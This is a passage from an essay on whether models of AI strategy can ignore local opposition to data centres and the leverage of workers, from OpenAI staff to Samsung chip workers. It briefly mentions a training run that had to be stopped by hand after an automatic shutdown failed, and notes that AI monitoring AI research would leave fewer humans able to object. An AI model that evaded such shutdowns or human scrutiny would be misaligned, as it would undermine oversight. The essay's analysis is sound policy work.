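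Kaplan's disclosure supports the defender on this last point, though it weakened her first premise. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, the run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 36 megawatts, roughly a fortieth of what Meta plans in Piqua. A lab can get that much power from data centres it already uses, so the run would go ahead even if opponents blocked every new site in the country.

Refusals may also have no effect on usable computing power while chips are in shorter supply than buildings. A company's usable capacity is the number of chips it can buy or the number it can house and power, whichever is smaller. If it can buy 100,000 chips and has room for 120,000, losing a tenth of the sites leaves room for 108,000, so it can still use every chip it buys. Losing a quarter leaves room for 90,000, so it can't use 10,000 of them. TSMC had no spare capacity on its main production lines for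 AI server chips in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that chips were a limit. But firms order chips for data centres they expect to open, so full production lines don't prove that they had spare sites.

Past growth is less reassuring than it looks because the companies adding capacity in 2025 mostly used sites they had secured years earlier, before residents in 49 states had organised. The refusals of 2026 would mostly affect growth in 2027 and later. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity. A company can't avoid a statewide moratorium by moving to another county.

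That 45% is capacity at risk, and the loss would be smaller. As an invented example, suppose restrictions stop half of it and 60% of the stopped projects find another American site. The country then ends up with 9% less than planned. If capacity would otherwise multiply by *g* every year, losing a share *x* of it delays the industry by

ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g) years.

| Share of capacity lost | Delay if capacity triples every year | Delay if it grows 1.5 times a year |
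|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 20% | 2 months | 7 months |
| 45% | 6.5 months | 18 months |

The defender is right about the first row while growth is fast. A month's delay is too short to change the conclusions of most lab-and-state models, and is well within the error of any forecast of 2030. But once growth slows, the same refusals cause a delay about three times as long. Epoch AI thinks growth may slow within a few years, because AI companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres and can't keep doubling that without dramatic economic change.

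The formula also assumes a single lasting loss. If opponents instead slowed annual growth from a factor of 3 to 2.5, the shortfall would reach 42% after three years. The evidence from 2026 fits either pattern. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, which does not look like growing resistance, but the restrictions that followed in New York and Texas apply to whole states.

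### Which models need the veto points

The third premise is close enough to the truth for questions such as whether a lab will train its next model, or whether Washington and Beijing could agree on a moratorium that starts next month, because the compute already exists and residents have no say over how its owners use it. The American lead could also survive a loss. The United States has 75% of the world's compute, five times China's 15%, and would still have almost three times as much as China if it lost 45% of its share.

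A modeller estimating how much compute a country will have in 2030 can't yet dismiss refusals as negligible, because evidence about where rejected projects end up is still missing. The model doesn't have to represent every town separately, but it does need to include state governments, which can stop construction across their whole territory.

These decisions may even affect how compute is distributed between labs. Residents who oppose a data centre seldom care which lab will use it, but a halt in Texas would hurt Anthropic more than a company whose sites are elsewhere. In a model where labs cut back on safety because they are nearly tied, a change in who is ahead could matter more than the loss of total capacity.

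Residents can't use a veto to direct a lab's research. The local measures of November 2026 restricted where and whether companies could build. A town may get quieter cooling or a contribution to the grid in return for accepting a data centre, but refusing one gives it no say over how carefully a lab tests its models. Pressure on the research has to come from people the lab needs while it is doing that research, such as skilled staff, its other scarce input.

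## Workers and the skills that labs need

The defence for leaving workers out of a lab-and-state model treats people outside the labs differently from people inside them.

1. Workers can change what a lab does only by withholding something it needs.
2. Most workers have nothing of that kind. A lab can build a system that replaces office staff without any help from office staff.
3. Lab staff do have skills that the lab needs, but they want what the lab wants. They chose to work there and often own shares in it.
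4. A model that includes the lab therefore already includes its staff, and it can ignore everyone else.

On this view, outsiders have a negligible effect, while staff have an indirect effect through their lab, which represents them much as a state is supposed to represent its citizens.

### What a walkout costs

Workers' bargaining power depends mainly on how much a stoppage costs the employer and how easily the employer can replace the strikers. If a stoppage costs L a week and replacing the strikers takes T weeks, refusing their demand costs about L × T, so the employer does better to grant any demand that costs less.

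Suppose 30 researchers run a lab's largest training jobs. Each week without them costs the lab $20 million, and replacing them takes 20 weeks, so they could extract up to $400 million, or about $13 million each. Now suppose a strike by 3,000 claims clerks costs an insurer $5 million a week, but the insurer can replace them with an AI system within two weeks. The clerks could extract at most $10 million, or about $3,300 each. Their strike would cost the lab that sells the AI system nothing and would bring it a new customer.

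The formula leaves out what workers would lose by acting on their threat. An employer will ignore a threat it doesn't expect them to carry out, so the threat is much stronger when a rival company is offering them jobs.

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI researchers and engineers are geopolitical actors in their own right. Reis draws partly on work by Haydn Belfield, who found that these workers' activism had been helped by a coherent culture and by the bargaining power that comes from high demand for scarce AI talent. Reis concedes that the workers' resistance seems to have lessened in recent years.

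### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Executives and investors spent the weekend trying to negotiate Altman's return. The board instead replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit.

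On Monday, staff circulated a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate both men. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 by the end of the day, or 97% of the company. In the text quoted by InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, and that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed.

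The remaining directors held out that night. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back under a mostly new board, less than five days after dismissing him.

A walkout by 97% of staff would have left almost nothing of the company, and no employer can replace 747 people in a week. One signatory wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. But the directors may have minded this less than an ordinary employer would. By the signatories' account, the board had told executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If the directors meant this, Microsoft's offer probably gave the threat its force, because the team would have carried on the same work at a company that the charity didn't control.

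The offer also meant that staff had less to lose by leaving. They had a financial stake in Altman's return too, because his dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors were also pushing for his return, and Microsoft had signalled that it wouldn't oppose it, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. It's impossible to say how many people would have signed without the shares or the offer. Signing wasn't binding, and the dispute ended before anyone had to go without pay.

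A model with a single player called "OpenAI" can't represent these five days in November 2023, because the board and nearly all of the staff wanted opposite things. A defender could split the lab into its board, executives and investors, and still leave out the staff on the grounds that they follow the executives. The events fit that reading, but we can't infer from them what would happen if staff wanted something that Altman and the investors opposed.

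Workers do not necessarily use their leverage to make a race safer. OpenAI's employees used theirs against the board, the only body in the company with a legal duty to put its mission ahead of profit.

### Letters about warnings and weapons

Some staff later had disputes with their executives. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies for a right to warn the public about AI's risks. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors and regulators, and promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

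That dispute also involved shares. OpenAI's exit agreements had allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. It abandoned this practice after press reports, shortly before the letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter and later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign such an agreement even though he thought refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. Few people would have made his choice, but equity doesn't align everyone's interests with the lab's.

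The clearest change since then is California's 2025 law on frontier developers, which protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It is uncertain how much the letter contributed, but a law like this gives employees who have information more influence, even if the lab could easily replace them.

Staff have had less success influencing military contracts lately. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement anyway. The Pentagon's May 1 announcement about AI on classified networks named eight companies, including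 Google, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google's deal from inside the company. He tried to build internal pressure against it, appealed to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and eventually messaged the chief executive. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in. Google then quietly signed the deal, and nobody evaluated the alternative framework Turner had proposed.

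Resignations followed one at a time. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the contracts in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over current military work, not fears of an AI apocalypse. The BBC spoke to several others, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

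A few departures spread over months do little harm to a company of Google's size. Google's staff would also have needed allies at other companies, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records obtained through a lawsuit to show that the military had close ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Even if Google's employees had won, they would have changed who sold AI to the Pentagon without keeping it off classified networks. A modeller asking in 2026 whether AI would be used on those networks could reasonably have left the employees out, but one asking in 2018 whether Google would continue with Maven would have needed to include them.

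### What Hollywood won

Screenwriters and actors do almost none of the work of building frontier AI, so they went on strike against the companies that might use AI to replace them. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days from May 2, 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118 days from July 14.

Under the writers' contract, studios can't count AI output as source material, because doing so could have reduced a writer's credit and pay. Studios also can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they provide was AI-generated. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves.

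Studios couldn't easily replace either group, but their losses built up slowly. They still had finished programmes to release, and halting production saved them money at first. This helps explain why the studios held out for months while OpenAI's board lasted only days.

The contracts bind studios, not labs. Amazon and Apple, which also develop AI, belong to the association that bargains for the studios, but the agreements cover only their film and television work. A studio that can't make its writers use a chatbot may buy fewer subscriptions, but scripts are a tiny share of any lab's market.

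Clauses like these could matter to labs if they spread to enough industries. Hyundai Motor's union has declared that "not a single robot can enter the factory without agreement", according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). The robot, Atlas, comes from Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai controls, so the union was bargaining with a developer's owner. But Hyundai hadn't agreed to the union's demand.

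Creative workers have put more direct pressure on labs without striking. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the case affected how labs acquire books more than whether they can train on them. In October 2025 OpenAI tightened its controls on people's likenesses in its video app Sora after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA. Neither episode slowed frontier AI, but a modeller estimating what labs will pay for training data should include authors in the model.

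### Workers in the chip supply chain

Labs can't do without what chip workers make. AI servers need a great many memory chips, and Newsday (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's supply.

In May 2026 nearly 48,000 Samsung workers planned to strike for 18 days, according to RTÉ's *Samsung union suspends planned strike after reaching tentative pay deal* (2026). South Korea's prime minister put the possible economic damage at up to 100 trillion won ($66 billion). Kwon (2026), in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*, reports that the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, had spoken of a loss of 18 trillion won in operating profit, or 1 trillion a day. An analyst at a Korean research institute expected a strike to raise memory prices and delay AI infrastructure in other countries.

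The planned strike at Samsung never began. A court ordered the union to keep enough people at work to protect equipment and materials, and ministers threatened to impose a settlement under emergency powers. The labour minister then mediated a deal on the eve of the strike. Members approved it with 74% in favour, according to Reuters' *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026).

The deal sets aside 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses (Quartz, 2026). Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, puts them at about $370,000 each for more than 60% of the workforce. Samsung's operating profit was 57.2 trillion won in the first quarter. If profit continued at that rate and chips earned nine-tenths of it, the bonuses would come to about 22 trillion won a year, more than Choi's estimate of the strike's cost. Samsung may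 have been thinking of later strikes, or of customers who would look for another supplier.

These workers had as much leverage over AI supply as any group outside the labs has shown. They used it to get a larger share of the profits from AI, and didn't ask for a say in how the chips are used. A tentative deal at SK Hynix in August tied workers even more closely to the boom. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports bonuses of roughly 700 million won per employee, with 60% paid in the company's shares.

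Taiwan's chip industry had its first strike on October 22, 2026, at the American company Micron, whose Taiwanese plants make about 60% of its output. Kommersant's *На Тайване впервые началась забастовка сотрудников полупроводниковой отрасли* (2026) reports that Micron had offered a one-off bonus of 68 months' salary. The union wanted 83 months' salary, plus regular payments tied to 15% of annual profit. Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, a key part of AI servers, according to The Straits Times' *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates* (2026). But the union limited the strike to one day to avoid disrupting production.

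The union at Micron's Taoyuan plant had timed the strike to coincide with another union's mediation over Micron's Taichung operations (Reuters, *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates*, 2026). The Taichung union settled the day before (AsiaOne, *Micron, Taiwan union sign deal, withdraw from mediation*, 2026). About 70% of the Taoyuan members then rejected Micron's offer (EconoTimes, *Micron Taoyuan Union Members Reject Profit-Sharing Proposal*, 2026).

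The stoppage that came closest to affecting AI supply was a June 2026 strike by South Korean drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that the strike disrupted construction of Samsung and SK Hynix plants. Builders can't stockpile wet concrete, so the strike affected their work immediately. Nobody has shown that it reduced the supply of AI chips, and any delay would affect only later production.

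South Korean unions may find it harder to repeat the result at Samsung. Kwon reports labour ministry guidance that bonuses tied to a fixed share of profit can't be the subject of a labour dispute. The bonus deal also divided the workforce, and *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) describes a sharp fall in the union's membership. Disputes continue over other matters, including where Samsung builds. *Samsung's Honam semiconductor investment faces union pushback as 80% oppose project* (Fan, 2026) covers one in the country's south-west.

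For most questions about AI strategy, a modeller can represent all this as a small yearly chance that memory supply is interrupted. That would not be enough for a question about how a government would respond to a strike.

### When AI does more of the research

Lab staff have the strongest case for being included in models of AI strategy, but that case may not last. AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. If an AI system can do a researcher's work, the lab loses less when she stops working and can replace her sooner.

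Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, can be used to estimate roughly how much a staff walkout would slow a lab's research. Suppose AI systems do a share *a* of the lab's research labour, can take on any of the remaining tasks, and keep running during the walkout. If all the staff leave and research compute stays the same, progress continues at *a*^0.55 of its previous speed.

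| Share of research labour done by AI | Slowdown if all staff leave | Slowdown if half leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 32% |
| 10% | 72% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 6% | 3% |
| 99% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

On these assumptions, a walkout that would once have stopped the lab becomes a minor nuisance.

The result depends heavily on whether AI can do the staff's remaining tasks. Suppose instead that every nine hours of AI work needs one hour of human direction that no AI can provide. A full walkout then stops all work, and losing half the staff slows progress by 32%, as in the first row, even though AI does 90% of the work. Each person also directs far more output than before, so the lab loses more output with each absence. Staff could gain power while there is still an essential task that AI can't do, and lose it quickly once AI can.

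A smaller group of essential workers, say 20 people, could agree on a demand more easily, but it would also be cheaper to satisfy. If losing them would cost a lab $400 million, the lab could pay each of them $10 million to stay and still save half. Samsung's workers settled for money, and a lab's most important researchers might too. If they did, their interests would match the lab's, as the defence claims, because the lab had paid them.

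Employees also have influence that doesn't depend on their output, because they can see what a lab is doing, refuse to take part and tell someone outside. In September 2026 a person had to stop an OpenAI training run by hand after the automatic shutdown failed. If AI systems both do the research and monitor it, fewer people will know enough to object. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar raised a similar worry in 2025 about soldiers and officials, whose cooperation a would-be dictator currently needs.

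The defense is probably becoming more accurate for ordinary engineers, because AI can increasingly do their work. It is harder to tell whether the same is true for the people who choose a lab's research directions. The best test of staff leverage, the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, happened before AI wrote much of any lab's code, so it doesn't show what a similar revolt would achieve now.

Labs could use ordinary absences to judge how much they depend on their staff. If most staff take the same week off and experiments still advance at close to the usual rate, the lab depends on them less than it did, although a single week would exaggerate this because people can set up work before they leave. The departure of a whole team is a better test, and outsiders can sometimes see whether its project falls behind. Pay is also evidence, because labs should bid less for experienced researchers if they need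 them less. If labs hire fewer people but pay a handful far more, human judgement has probably become the bottleneck.

Labs' concessions to workers are the hardest evidence to interpret. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its managers were still listening to researchers even though AI was already doing much of the work, but they may have just found the researchers' evidence convincing. It would be much stronger evidence that models of AI strategy should include workers if a lab gave in to a demand its executives had already refused, made by staff who had no job offers from rivals.
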